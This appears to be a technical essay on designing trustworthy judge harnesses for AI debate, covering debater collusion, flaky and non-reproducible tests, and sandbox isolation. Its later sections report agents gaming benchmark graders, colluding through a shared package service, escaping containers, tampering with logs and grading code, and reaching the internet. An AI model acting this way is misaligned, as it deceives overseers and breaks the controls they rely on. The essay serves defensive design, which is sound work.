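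Another approach is to tolerate small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the results of each operation in a neural network vary between GPUs that run it correctly. Its search ignores differences within that range and traces larger ones to a single operation. In ordinary use, the system added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B, a language model.

The system can judge the last operation by checking its result against the largest rounding error theoretically possible. This limit is loose, and up to 2.4% of the researchers' attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded under it. No attack succeeded against the tighter, measured limits, but applying those requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority. That requirement removes the main advantage of refereed delegation, which is that it needs only one honest participant.

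Tolerances also help only with numbers that should be nearly equal. They don't help with the leap-day test, which returns either 28 February or 1 March, or with a test that fails only when two parts of a program finish in an unusual order.

### When the debaters collude

If both debaters report the same false result, there is no dispute, so the judge accepts it. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that their referee will also accept a wrong output if every party is dishonest.

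A debater can also lose on purpose. Suppose the defender reports the true final state and the challenger reports a false one. If the defender then lies about a state in the middle, the search will lead to that lie. The judge will rule for the challenger and accept the false result.

Rerunning only the disputed step depends on at least one debater being honest, which is a serious problem in AI debate because the two debaters may be copies of one model. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for checking the output of AI models on a blockchain, gives the chance that at least one of m participants is honest as 1 − pᵐ, where p is the chance that any one of them is dishonest. If p is 0.5, ten participants give a 99.9% chance, but two give only 75%. The formula also assumes that participants are dishonest independently of each other. Two copies of a model may share the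 same aims, in which case the second adds almost nothing to the chance that one is honest. They may also share the same blind spots, and an error that both miss does as much harm as one they agree to hide.

Checking an opponent's results takes effort, and if lies are rare it may not be worth it. This problem remains even if, as defenders of debate can argue, a zero-sum game removes the motive to collude because a debater wins by exposing the other's lie. Conway and colleagues analyse the problem as the "verifier's dilemma". Let C be the cost of checking, R the reward for catching a false result, and L the checker's loss if a false result gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a false result is above C/(R + L). If C is 1, R is 60 and L is 40, that threshold is 1%, so a party that cheats less often than that can expect a rational opponent never to check.

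They solve this by penalising verifiers who do no work. Some verifiers must respond before the result is public, and a verifier can find out whether it is one of them only by computing the result. A judge with two debaters can more simply require each to commit to a final hash before seeing the other's, so that a lazy challenger has nothing to copy. This does not stop two models that have coordinated their answers or would independently choose the same lie.

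The judge can make collusion harder by letting outsiders challenge the result, as rollups do. Collusion would then succeed only if everyone able to check the result stayed silent. But the colluders could enter many false challengers to exhaust an honest one, or pose as allies of an honest challenger and lose on purpose. Nehab and Teixeira address both problems by requiring participants to commit at the start to the program's intermediate states as well as its final one. An impostor who plants a false state has a different commitment from the honest participants, so its defeat does not count against them. The number of matches an honest participant must win grows only with the logarithm of the number of opponents, so a tournament of 301 participants takes nine rounds. This is probably the best available defense against collusion when the program is public, but it does not help when only the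 two debaters may see the program.

The judge could also rerun randomly chosen parts of undisputed runs. If a lie is confined to one of 1,000 equal segments and the judge reruns one segment, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the lie. Such checks could deter collusion over many debates if the penalty were very large, but they offer little protection in any single debate.

### When the debaters agree on the run

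If the debaters agree that the library returned 1 March and dispute only whether it should have, the search has nothing to find.

Agreement can also hide a mistake. Ye and colleagues point out that in two leading rollups, Arbitrum Nitro and Optimism Bedrock, the referee checks whether one compiled program was executed correctly, not whether that program follows the rules it is supposed to. Everyone in a dispute has to use that program, so if it has a bug, they can all get the same wrong result and nobody will challenge it.

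Their own system checks each step against the published rules of the Ethereum blockchain. Participants can therefore use programs from different teams, and one correct program is enough to expose a bug in the others. Adapting two existing programs required changes to only 99 and 148 lines of code.

A debate about the scheduling library could work the same way if renewals had an exact rule. The challenger could run the rule, the defender could run the library, and a difference between their dates would show that the library breaks the rule. But the library's documentation may not cover 29 February. Doubly-efficient debate lets the judge ask a person how renewals should handle that date, as one step of the argument. The result is then only as reliable as the person's answer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees can hold when human judges are wrong about some questions.

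## Whether the failure will happen again

An honest challenger can see the leap-day test fail, submit its package, and then learn that the test passed in the judge's harness. A judge that always treats this as proof of lying will sometimes rule against the debater who was right, but if it always excuses the mismatch, a dishonest challenger can invent a failure and call it intermittent. The judge therefore needs to know why a real failure might not recur and how far it can prevent that.

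### A leap-day failure that depends on the clock

Suppose the date library correctly moves 29 February 2025 back to 28 February, but the scheduling library has a subtler bug. The leap-day test supplies a start date without a time of day, so the scheduling library takes the time from the machine's clock. It converts the local date and time to UTC, the international standard time, calculates the renewal date one year ahead, and converts the result back to a local date.

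Both conversions use time zone data, a table of how far each region's clocks are from UTC. New versions come out when governments change their clocks. Suppose the customer's country was five hours behind UTC in February 2024 and moved permanently to four hours behind later that year. If the challenger runs the test at 23:30 local time, the library records the start as 04:30 UTC on 1 March 2024 and the renewal as 04:30 UTC on 1 March 2025. It then converts the renewal to 00:30 on 1 March with current data, but to 23:30 on 28 February with data from before the change.

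| Local time on the machine's clock | Renewal date, old time zone data | Renewal date, current time zone data |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 28 February | 28 February |
| 23:30 | 28 February | 1 March |

The bug is real, because customers in that country who subscribed late that evening get the wrong date. But the test fails only when it is run between 23:00 and midnight with current time zone data. A judge who runs it at noon, or with old time zone data, will see it pass on every run.

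### What differs between two runs

Rebuilding old software can help show what else can change. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt packages from 29 snapshots, taken between 2015 and 2024, of the package collection for Nix, a tool for installing software. Nix let them use the original version of every dependency, so any new failure had to have another cause. They read the logs of 373 failed builds, many of which had failed while running the package's own tests.

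In 179 cases the build failed on every retry, although it had once succeeded. The most common identified cause, in 44 cases, was a test that relied on the date of the original build. One such test used a security certificate that expired in November 2021. Another 24 failures came from a different version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and 18 from different hardware. One test required a calculation to match to the sixteenth decimal place, and it passed on an older processor but failed on newer ones.

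The other 194 builds failed and then succeeded on a retry, with nothing deliberately changed. Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, caused 135 of these failures. In one package, four of 5,673 tests reported errors on the first attempt and none did on the next. Race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first, caused another 19.

Losing network access can also change a test's verdict. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, repeated 1,929 old evaluations in which tests had graded a coding agent's repair of a real program. They ran each one without network access, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. In 23 evaluations, all six runs contradicted the original verdict. Nine of these needed a web page that the tests could no longer reach, and seven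 followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven remain unexplained, but they matched the original verdict when the researchers ran them on a second machine.

Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave different results across the three normal runs. Lasting differences between the old set-up and the new one were about ten times as common in this set as chance variation. A judge whose rerun disagrees with a log should probably look for a difference in the environment before it suspects chance or a lie. But these evaluations came from a well-maintained benchmark, and tests that a debater writes in a hurry may vary more.

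### Fixing the software

The simplest remedy is to pin dependencies, which means naming the exact version of each outside library. A lock file lists every library a program uses, with its version and usually its hash. Without one, a recipe that names only "the date library" installs whichever version is newest that day. But a lock file often covers only libraries written in the program's own language. Time zone data may come with the operating system, so the judge can match every line of the challenger's lock file and still have the wrong time zone table.

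A container image includes the operating system's files as well. Recipes usually start from a base image identified by a tag such as "Python 3.11". The publisher can move that tag to a new image at any time, whereas a digest, the image's hash, always refers to the same files. Any packages the recipe installs on top of the base image need pinning too.

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tried to rebuild images from 5,298 container recipes that had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built. Of the 1,096 images they could compare with the originals, half had different versions of at least 22.6% of their packages, and only 70 had the same version of every package. Of the recipes for Docker's official images, 88% still built. Pinning was associated with a small increase in successful rebuilds.

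A digest is also useless if nobody has kept the image. Of the 3,620 original images the researchers looked for, 2,079 were no longer available. The judge should therefore archive the image it builds at the start of the debate, along with all its packages. This would also avoid the problem Ding and colleagues had when switching to newly rebuilt images altered 16 of their 1,929 verdicts.

Pinning can be unfair if the list of packages reflects only one debater's needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a grading set-up that supplied only the libraries each task's official solution needed. They tried it on 11 tasks, chosen because the official solution changed a library's version. The official solution passed every time, but six of 15 other accepted solutions failed because the set-up lacked a library version they used. All six passed once the researchers added the missing versions. In a debate,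 the judge should therefore archive the packages that either side's recipe requires, and treat a missing library as a fault in the harness.

Even a complete image leaves out the kernel, the processor and the clock, which belong to the machine that runs it.

### Reproducible builds

An archived program is good evidence about the source code only if it came from that code. If the build is reproducible, several people can build the library separately and compare hashes, so the judge doesn't have to trust any one of them.

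Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked for more than ten years to make its packages reproducible. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports results from a service that rebuilds each package in the environment recorded when Debian first built it. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, runs a separate test that varies the build conditions to find packages whose output depends on them. Debian now keeps most new packages out of its next release if they are not reproducible, and also keeps out packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are.

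Container images are much less reproducible. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built each image twice from the container recipes of 2,000 public projects and compared the hashes.

| Software | Share that built | Share identical bit for bit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, recorded environment | Not stated | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's next release, varied conditions | 98.7% | 95.4% | Reproducible Builds |
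| Nix packages, 2015–2024 | 99.3% to 99.95%, except in one 2015 snapshot | Up to 93%, in 2024 | Malka and colleagues |
| Container recipes from 2023 | 72% | None | Malka and colleagues |
| Container recipes, built twice | 56% | 2.7%, or 21.3% with fixed timestamps | Solarin |

The Debian and Nix figures are for ordinary Intel and AMD processors. The gap between these figures and those for the containers is not entirely due to the tools. Volunteers maintain the packages in Debian and Nix, while the container recipes came from all kinds of projects. Nix already pinned every dependency in its early years, when its rate was only 35%, so much of the later improvement must have come from people fixing individual causes.

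*Nix* (2026) cites earlier work in which Nix recreated 99.99% of build environments. The programs built in those environments differed more often than the environments did, commonly because the build had written the current time into its output. A different timestamp changes the hash but would rarely change a renewal date. The low figures for containers therefore overstate the risk that a test will behave differently. The changed package versions in the 2023 recipes are more worrying, because a new version of a date library can easily change a date.

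Reproducible builds show that the judge has the right program, but not that it will do the same thing twice. Two identical copies of the scheduling library will return different dates if one runs at noon and the other at 23:30. Published code also doesn't always run as supplied, and *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) reports that only ten of 18 collections of code for demonstrating security flaws worked unmodified. Most of the enclave software that Wilde and colleagues examined could not be matched to its source.

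### Fixing the clock, the seed and the order of events

The run itself will repeat only if the harness controls everything the program reads from outside. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives three options for handling the random elements of a run when testing AI agents: controlling, replaying, or at least logging them. It adds that current testing tools provide little support for any of these.

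The clock is fairly easy to control, because the harness can answer every request for the time with a value that the judge has set. But if the judge always sets the clock to noon, the leap-day test will pass every time and miss the bug. The challenger should therefore state the clock setting and the version of the time zone data in its package, and the defender can object if no real machine could have that combination.

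Most programs get random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A test that picks a random start date will pick the same one again if the package includes the seed. Some programs take their random numbers from the operating system instead, and the harness must then replace that source as well.

The order of events is harder to hold constant. A program may run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time, and the operating system decides from moment to moment which of them proceed. If two threads update the same subscription, the renewal date may depend on which one finishes last. Deterministic execution makes the threads take turns according to a fixed rule. Malka and colleagues mention containers that make a build fully deterministic in this way but slow it down. A fixed rule can also hide a bug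 if it never produces the order that causes the failure.

Record-and-replay avoids that problem by saving what happened in one run. A recorder logs each clock reading, random number and network reply, and the points at which the operating system switched between threads. On replay, the program gets the same values at the same points, so a failure that occurred once in a thousand runs recurs on every replay. The recorder must already be on when the failure happens, though, and it slows the program down, which can change the timing enough to prevent the failure. A recording also fits only one version of the program. If a repaired version reads the clock once more than the original, the saved values no longer match its calls.

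The judge should treat a recording as an input to the program, not as evidence that the recorded events happened. The challenger could edit it so that the clock runs backwards or a server sends a reply that no real server would send. The program would then fail in the replay, but the failure would show only that it mishandles impossible conditions. The defender needs to see the recording to make this objection.

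### How often tests fail by chance

Flaky tests cause a noticeable share of the failures that developers see. *AgentAssay* (2026) puts the share at 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of Travis, a service that runs projects' tests automatically, in which 18% of test runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky. That comes to about 2.3% of all runs.

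The rate for a single test can be far lower. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, using about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 different tests, 62 both passed and failed on the same release, and half of those failed in about 0.09% of runs or less. Three failed in at least 99% of runs, so a judge who ran one of them once would almost certainly have mistaken it for a consistent failure.

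A test's past record is only a rough guide to whether it will fail again. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects of the OpenStack cloud software and stable in others. Tests written by AI agents may also be less reliable than those written by people. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic analysis flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human ones, mainly because they used random values or files carelessly. However, many of the flagged tests may be stable.

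All these rates are for ordinary work, where nobody is looking for a flaky failure, but a challenger in a debate may be trying to find one.

### One failure in 300 runs

Suppose the scheduling library is correct, but one of its tests fails in 1% of runs because the test itself is careless about timing. The chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that a single run fails. If the challenger runs the test 300 times, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95. As with attested runs, it can then submit a genuine, signed log of one failure and leave out the other 299 runs.

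The challenger can also get a failure without repeating any test. If the library has 300 tests that each fail in 1% of runs, running the whole set once gives the same 95% chance of at least one failure.

The judge might try to guard against this by running the test ten times. With p at 1%, all ten runs will pass 90.4% of the time, so the judge will usually and correctly dismiss the challenge. But if the library has a real bug that produces a wrong date in 1% of runs, all ten runs will also pass 90.4% of the time. The judge will miss the bug as often as it clears the correct library, because the test fails at the same rate in both cases.

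| Failure rate of a single run | Chance that a challenger sees a failure in 300 runs | Chance that a judge sees one in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.09% | 24% | 0.9% | 3,328 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.1% | 29,956 |

If the test failed in more than about 26% of runs, the judge would have less than a 5% chance of seeing ten passes in a row. After ten passes, the judge can therefore reject a claim that the test usually fails, but not a claim that it occasionally fails.

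The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but Kim and colleagues warn that they often are not. Runs on the same machine share its clock, load and stored files, so failures may come in clusters with long gaps between them. A judge therefore learns more from the same number of runs by varying the conditions. The leap-day bug is an extreme case because, with current time zone data, it appears only between 23:00 and midnight. Ten reruns at random times of day would catch it 35% of the time, ten at noon would never catch it, and one run in each hour of the day would be certain to catch it.

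### Rules for rerunning

Rerunning the test more times is sometimes enough. If the leap-day test takes half a second, 299 runs take two and a half minutes, but for a test that takes an hour, they take more than 12 days. Even 299 runs would show only that the failure occurs, not whether the library or the test is at fault.

A better rule is to make the challenger state how often the test fails before the judge runs it. Suppose the challenger says the test fails half the time, and the judge agrees beforehand to accept this if at least three of ten runs fail. A test that does fail half the time will meet this standard 94.5% of the time. One that fails in 1% of runs will meet it about once in 8,800 attempts, so a challenger gains almost nothing by searching through 300 runs for a chance failure.

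The judge can often stop sooner. *AgentAssay* adapts sequential analysis, in which the judge would reassess the evidence after each run and stop once it is strong enough. Here, a failure is 50 times as likely at a failure rate of 50% as at 1%, so the first failure strongly favours the challenger. A pass is about twice as likely at 1% as at 50%, so five passes in a row favour the defender by about 30 to 1.

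Neither rule helps with rare failures, so for those the judge should require a recorded seed or schedule (the order in which the threads ran). Once the challenger has found the one run in 300 that fails, it can submit that run's seed or schedule, and the judge should see the failure on the first attempt. The number of runs the challenger made then no longer matters. Trying 300 seeds to find one that breaks the program is a legitimate way to find a bug, as is trying 300 start dates. The debaters can examine the repeated failure and argue about whether the test or the library caused it.

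The judge must also avoid the opposite mistake of repeating a test until it passes. Ding and colleagues mention a coding-agent training system that retries a failing official solution up to ten times. That may be sensible when the solution is already known to be good. In a debate it would heavily favour the defender, because a program that fails 90% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

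The judge should announce its rule before the first run. Ding and colleagues declared one of their experiments inconclusive because an official solution crashed in one of its three runs, and their rules required all three to pass. They did not drop the task or repeat the run, since changing the rule after seeing the result would have let them choose the conclusion. They suggest running the official solution several times beforehand to screen out unstable tasks. A judge could do the same with a version of the program that both debaters accept as sound, if there is one.

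### Who bears the burden

When a failure does not reproduce, the challenger should normally bear the burden of proof. It chose the test, could repeat the run as often as it liked, and was best placed to record the clock, the seed and the library versions. The defender cannot prove that a failure never happened. If an unrepeated failure counted against the defender, a challenger could defeat any program by inventing a log and claiming that the bug is rare.

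The judge should set the failed package aside rather than count it as evidence that the program works. A program with a real 1% bug would probably still pass ten runs in a row. If the program will control something dangerous, the judge may have good reason to request several hundred more runs before accepting the defender's case.

The burden should shift to the defender if the defender made the failure impossible to repeat. The defender may have withdrawn an old version of a library, or closed a service that the test needs. A defender who wrote the program could also make it use the clock or a random number for no good reason, so that its failures never repeat reliably. The judge can discourage this by requiring, before the debate begins, that the program get the time and any random numbers from the harness. If the program gets them elsewhere and its results vary, the defender should have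 to explain why.

If debates penalised every failure that does not reproduce, as AIxCC did, challengers would learn to report only bugs that appear every time. Errors that depend on timing, which can be serious, would go unreported. The judge could instead penalise challengers for making false claims. Suppose a challenger says that the leap-day test always fails. If the test passes at noon, the claim is false. If the challenger says that the test fails between 23:00 and midnight with current time zone data, the judge can check by setting the clock to 23:30 and running the test once.

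## Whether a debater's code can corrupt the harness

Setting the clock to 23:30 settles the leap-day dispute only if the harness reports the date the library returned. A rerun executes code from parties who want a particular result. The challenger's package could contain a program that reports 1 March whatever the library does. The defender may have written the library, which could detect the harness and return 28 February there but 1 March to customers. The judge should therefore treat both sides' code as hostile, even if it expects most packages to contain no deceptive code.

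### Graders that gave full marks for no work

Benchmarks for AI agents face the same problem, because they usually have to run an agent's code to grade it. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known benchmarks with an agent that attacked the scoring. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

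The same team automated such audits with BenchJack, a system described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). BenchJack maps the places where an agent's data reaches the grader, looks for flaws there, then builds and runs an attack. The attack may use only what a model could see and do in a normal run. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws.

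Most of these benchmarks could be exploited because the grader either shared an environment with the agent or accepted output that the agent's code could have written. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, restored its original test files before running them, but ran them alongside any new files the agent had added. The testing program automatically loaded one type of file, and nine lines in such a file could change every result to a pass. In FrontierSWE, the agent could write to the file that the system later read to get the score. AgentBench ran some answers as code with the grader's privileges.

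Patching these flaws was harder than finding them. The first patches stopped nearly all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, only four patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. Repeated rounds of attack and patching brought that share below 10% on those four benchmarks, and to zero on two of them. The benchmarks that stayed vulnerable tended to be those where the agent and grader shared an environment, which Wang and colleagues consider a design choice that patches can't fix.

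An audit like this shows that an attack exists but doesn't measure how often agents would use it. But agents do attack graders without being asked. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

### Running the test in one place and judging it in another

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a redesign called SplitBench. In one task, an agent must extend a small scripting language so that it can pick out every second letter of a text, turning "abcdef" into "ace". The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies the files the agent has changed, but only those in folders the task allows, onto a fresh copy of the original environment.

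A small program in this fresh environment, the adapter, receives the expression to evaluate but not the expected answer. It evaluates the expression in the modified language and returns the result. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right form and size, and a separate grading program then compares it with the expected answer, "ace". The grading program and the expected answers stay outside the test environment.

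Security engineers call this privilege separation, because each part gets only the access it needs. SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment, including the adapter, and send any reply. The grader checks only the value, so a report that "all tests passed" has no effect. To get a false pass, the code would have to send "ace" without having seen it, which usually means solving the task.

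A clean container does not by itself stop a debater's code from corrupting the harness. Houlamy and colleagues cite a system by Zeng and colleagues that moved the grader into a separate, clean container but still computed the verdict where the agent's code ran. The strongest attacker succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

In a debate, SplitBench protects against false passes but not false failures. A false pass requires the right answer, but a challenger wants a false failure, which any wrong date can produce. If the challenger's code shares an environment with the library, it can send back a wrong date, such as 1 March, or make the library crash.

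The challenger's program should therefore run first, in its own sandbox, and print an input, as ARBITER's generators did. The harness checks that the input is a legal start date and passes it to a second sandbox, which contains the library and the judge's adapter but none of the challenger's code. Installation commands in the recipe could also run the challenger's code next to the library, so the judge can require the recipe to be a list of package hashes and settings instead.

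The defender's code runs in the second sandbox, where it could forge a passing result. But the judge recorded the library's hash before the challenger chose an input, so the defender cannot add a special answer for that input afterwards. A library that calculates dates correctly only when it detects the harness would still pass the test. The challenger's best reply would be to show the judge the lines that detect the harness.

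### Eight guarantees and how to test them

Houlamy and colleagues set four goals for a grader, listed in the first four rows of the table below. A judge's harness has four more, because the judge must also be able to show both debaters afterward what ran and under which conditions.

| Guarantee | How the harness provides it | How the judge can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual isolation | It accepts a debater's work through one channel, with limits on type and size | Leave a marked file outside the permitted folders and check that it never reaches the run |
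| Verdict integrity | A program outside the sandbox compares the returned value with the expected one | Submit a package that prints "FAILED" without calling the library |
| Separation of test cases | Each case gets a new environment, which the harness then deletes | Have one case alter a file and check that the next case sees the original |
| Access control | It blocks the network, apart from any services on a short list | Try to contact a server that the judge is watching |
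| Known clean start | It identifies the base image by hash | Offer an altered image under the same name |
| Resource limits | It caps time, memory, disk space and output | Submit packages that exceed each cap |
| Recorded version | It publishes a hash of its code, settings and images before the debate | Change one setting and check that the hash changes |
| Complete reporting | A log outside the sandbox records every run, including crashes | Stop a run halfway and look for it in the log |

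Known attacks show why each of these matters. In one task of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent could replace a download tool that the test setup later used. The replacement then installed a test program that always reported success. This attack breaks both isolation and the clean start. SplitBench avoids the attack because the tool is outside the folders that SplitBench copies.

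Another Terminal-Bench task requires a program that works in both Python and C. The original tests ran both versions in one environment, so the Python version could replace the compiled C program with one that printed the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two in separate environments.

Output from a debater's code can also harm the program or model that reads it. One grading program written for SplitBench used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, placed the agent's answer in an AI judge's prompt without marking where it began or ended, so the answer could instruct the judge to approve it. The harness should return dates, numbers and fixed codes where it can, because they leave no room for such an instruction, and label any free text, such as an error message, as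 a debater's words.

When code hits a resource limit, there has to be a way to decide who is to blame. SplitBench counts a crash or a timeout in the test environment against the agent, but treats the attempt as invalid if the container software is at fault. Using two sandboxes makes blame just as clear in a debate. The package fails if the challenger's generator runs out of memory, but if the library runs out of memory on a legal date, the challenger may have found a bug.

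Reports can be wrong because they leave something out. The grader of MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark, caught any error during scoring and returned no score, and later steps did not treat the missing score as a failure. *BenchShield* (2026) records every step that can affect a score, because an agent's transcript leaves out facts such as which folders the environment could reach and what went into the grader. In a debate, the record should also include packages that the harness rejected. Otherwise a challenger could send 300 packages and let the judge see only one.

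The judge should also test the whole harness on programs whose faults are already known. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use checks of this kind to decide which benchmark graders to trust. A grader must accept a correct solution, reject some wrong ones, and give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. They also remove one of the grader's checks to see whether any trial solution exposes the gap. For the leap-day debate, the judge could use one copy of the library with a planted bug and one with the bug repaired. Wang and colleagues recommend submitting an empty answer to every task, since any credit for it reveals a flaw. Similarly, an empty package should never count as a failure of the library.

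### How well the separation held

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert tasks to SplitBench from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. Of the 202 tasks, 180 could be converted. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 pieces of agents' work. Of the 18 disagreements, five came from an original grader that counted crashed tests as passes, and twelve from agents that had changed or added test files.

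The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks to test their conversions. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but the zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers admitted only conversions that rejected their attacks. In a better test afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, once knowing only the general design and once after reading the task's grading code but not the expected answers.

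| Outcome | Knew the design | Read the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own safeguards stopped the attempt | 41 | 12 |
| SplitBench rejected the work | 117 | 126 |
| Weak original tests let it pass | 14 | 33 |
| It used answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| It faked the requested program | 0 | 3 |
| An error in the conversion let it pass | 1 | 1 |
| A flaw in SplitBench let it pass | 0 | 0 |

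SplitBench rejected 84% of attempts in the first condition and 75% in the second, excluding those that the safeguards stopped. Most of the successful attempts exploited tests that accept wrong work, which no harness can correct. For example, one task was to report the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million.

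The three fakes are closer to what a dishonest defender might do. In one, the task was to make a library reject a dangerous type of input. The attacker left the library unfixed and replaced the adapter's function with one that detected the dangerous input and reported a rejection. The grader received the right value and had no way to check how the code had produced it.

The researchers did not test some important attacks. They told the attacker not to escape its container, raise its privileges or attack the network controls, partly because its safeguards would otherwise have made it refuse. Also, 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the original test program's report of whether older features work, and an agent could forge that report. These tasks check the new feature by value, so the forgery alone cannot produce a pass, but a debate might be about an older feature.

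Separation added little to the agents' working time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median attempt took 157 seconds under SplitBench and 152 under the original system. For GPT 6.1 Sol, it took 280 and 279 seconds. These figures do not measure the overhead of starting a new environment for every case, which would matter more to a judge who runs a half-second test 299 times.

SplitBench also does not support tasks that depend on speed, clock control, or comparing several fresh runs. A judge needs clock control to reproduce the leap-day bug at 23:30 and repeated runs to deal with flaky tests, so a debate harness would have to add both.

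### Sandboxes that were not sealed

An attack on a grader usually stays inside the agent's intended environment, but in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of theirs. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that the agents' sandboxes had controls meant to block internet access but could install software through Artifactory, an internal package service.

That service let the agents get around several controls. They shared a login to it and used it to leave each other notes, first in files and later in folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. One run stored its own container image in the service under a trusted image's name.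 OpenAI found no sign that any other run had loaded the substitute. A harness that requests images by hash should have refused it.

A shared service like this would be especially harmful in a debate, where the judge may be relying on the debaters not to coordinate. If both debaters can write to the same package store, they can use it to exchange messages.

On 19 July, agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. In a separate run that day, agents based on another model found key material that earlier agents left in the package service and used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI has also said that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). An attacker with that much access could change the rule that decides the verdict, and the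 sandbox would show nothing unusual.

Winning the evaluation was one of the agents' main goals. Greenblatt reports that they found a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A log is therefore useful to the judge only if the code under test cannot access it. The judge also should not rely on an AI model to interpret a suspicious log. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR used models to analyse the agents' records, and that its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

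A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the alert to the evaluation but decided that they did not need to stop the run. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, they identified the agents' part in it. A judge could avoid this discretion by announcing that any unexplained network connection voids a run.

In other tests, the people running them wrongly believed that the environment was offline. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The environment, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, was misconfigured, and the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. OpenAI's models reached the internet in the same way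 when Irregular tested them. By September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, which it assesses in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, and they then acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events the institute identified.

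This rate of breakouts is low, but it counts only known incidents, and the operators had thought the environments were sealed. The judge should not accept a configuration file as proof that a sandbox is offline. Before each debate, the harness can run a harmless package that tries to contact a server the judge runs outside the sandbox. If the server records a visit, the sandbox is open. This test can still miss an indirect route like Artifactory, so a debate harness should have no live package service. The judge can archive the packages beforehand and copy them in.

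### Containers, virtual machines and separate machines

Containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container reach the others. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, gives each run its own kernel. To escape, the code must usually defeat the hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines. The judge can also put the sandbox on a separate physical machine, connected to the rest of the harness only by a narrow channel for inputs and results.

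| Barrier | What the code shares with the rest of the harness | What could let it out | Cost to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, processor and memory | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Lowest, and existing images run unchanged |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor, processor and memory | A hypervisor flaw or a careless setting | Some extra memory and set-up |
| Separate machine | The channel for inputs and results | A flaw in the software that reads results, or another network connection | A second machine, which the judge must wipe between debates |

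The events of 19 July show that a container can fail even against a publicly known flaw. OpenAI afterwards required microVMs for all such research sandboxes and at first denied them any outbound network access.

Virtual machines can fail too. On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. The second then tried to reach the internet, and separate network controls stopped it until it found a way through Artifactory. That these controls delayed it after the sandbox had failed is a good argument for having several barriers that do not depend on each other.

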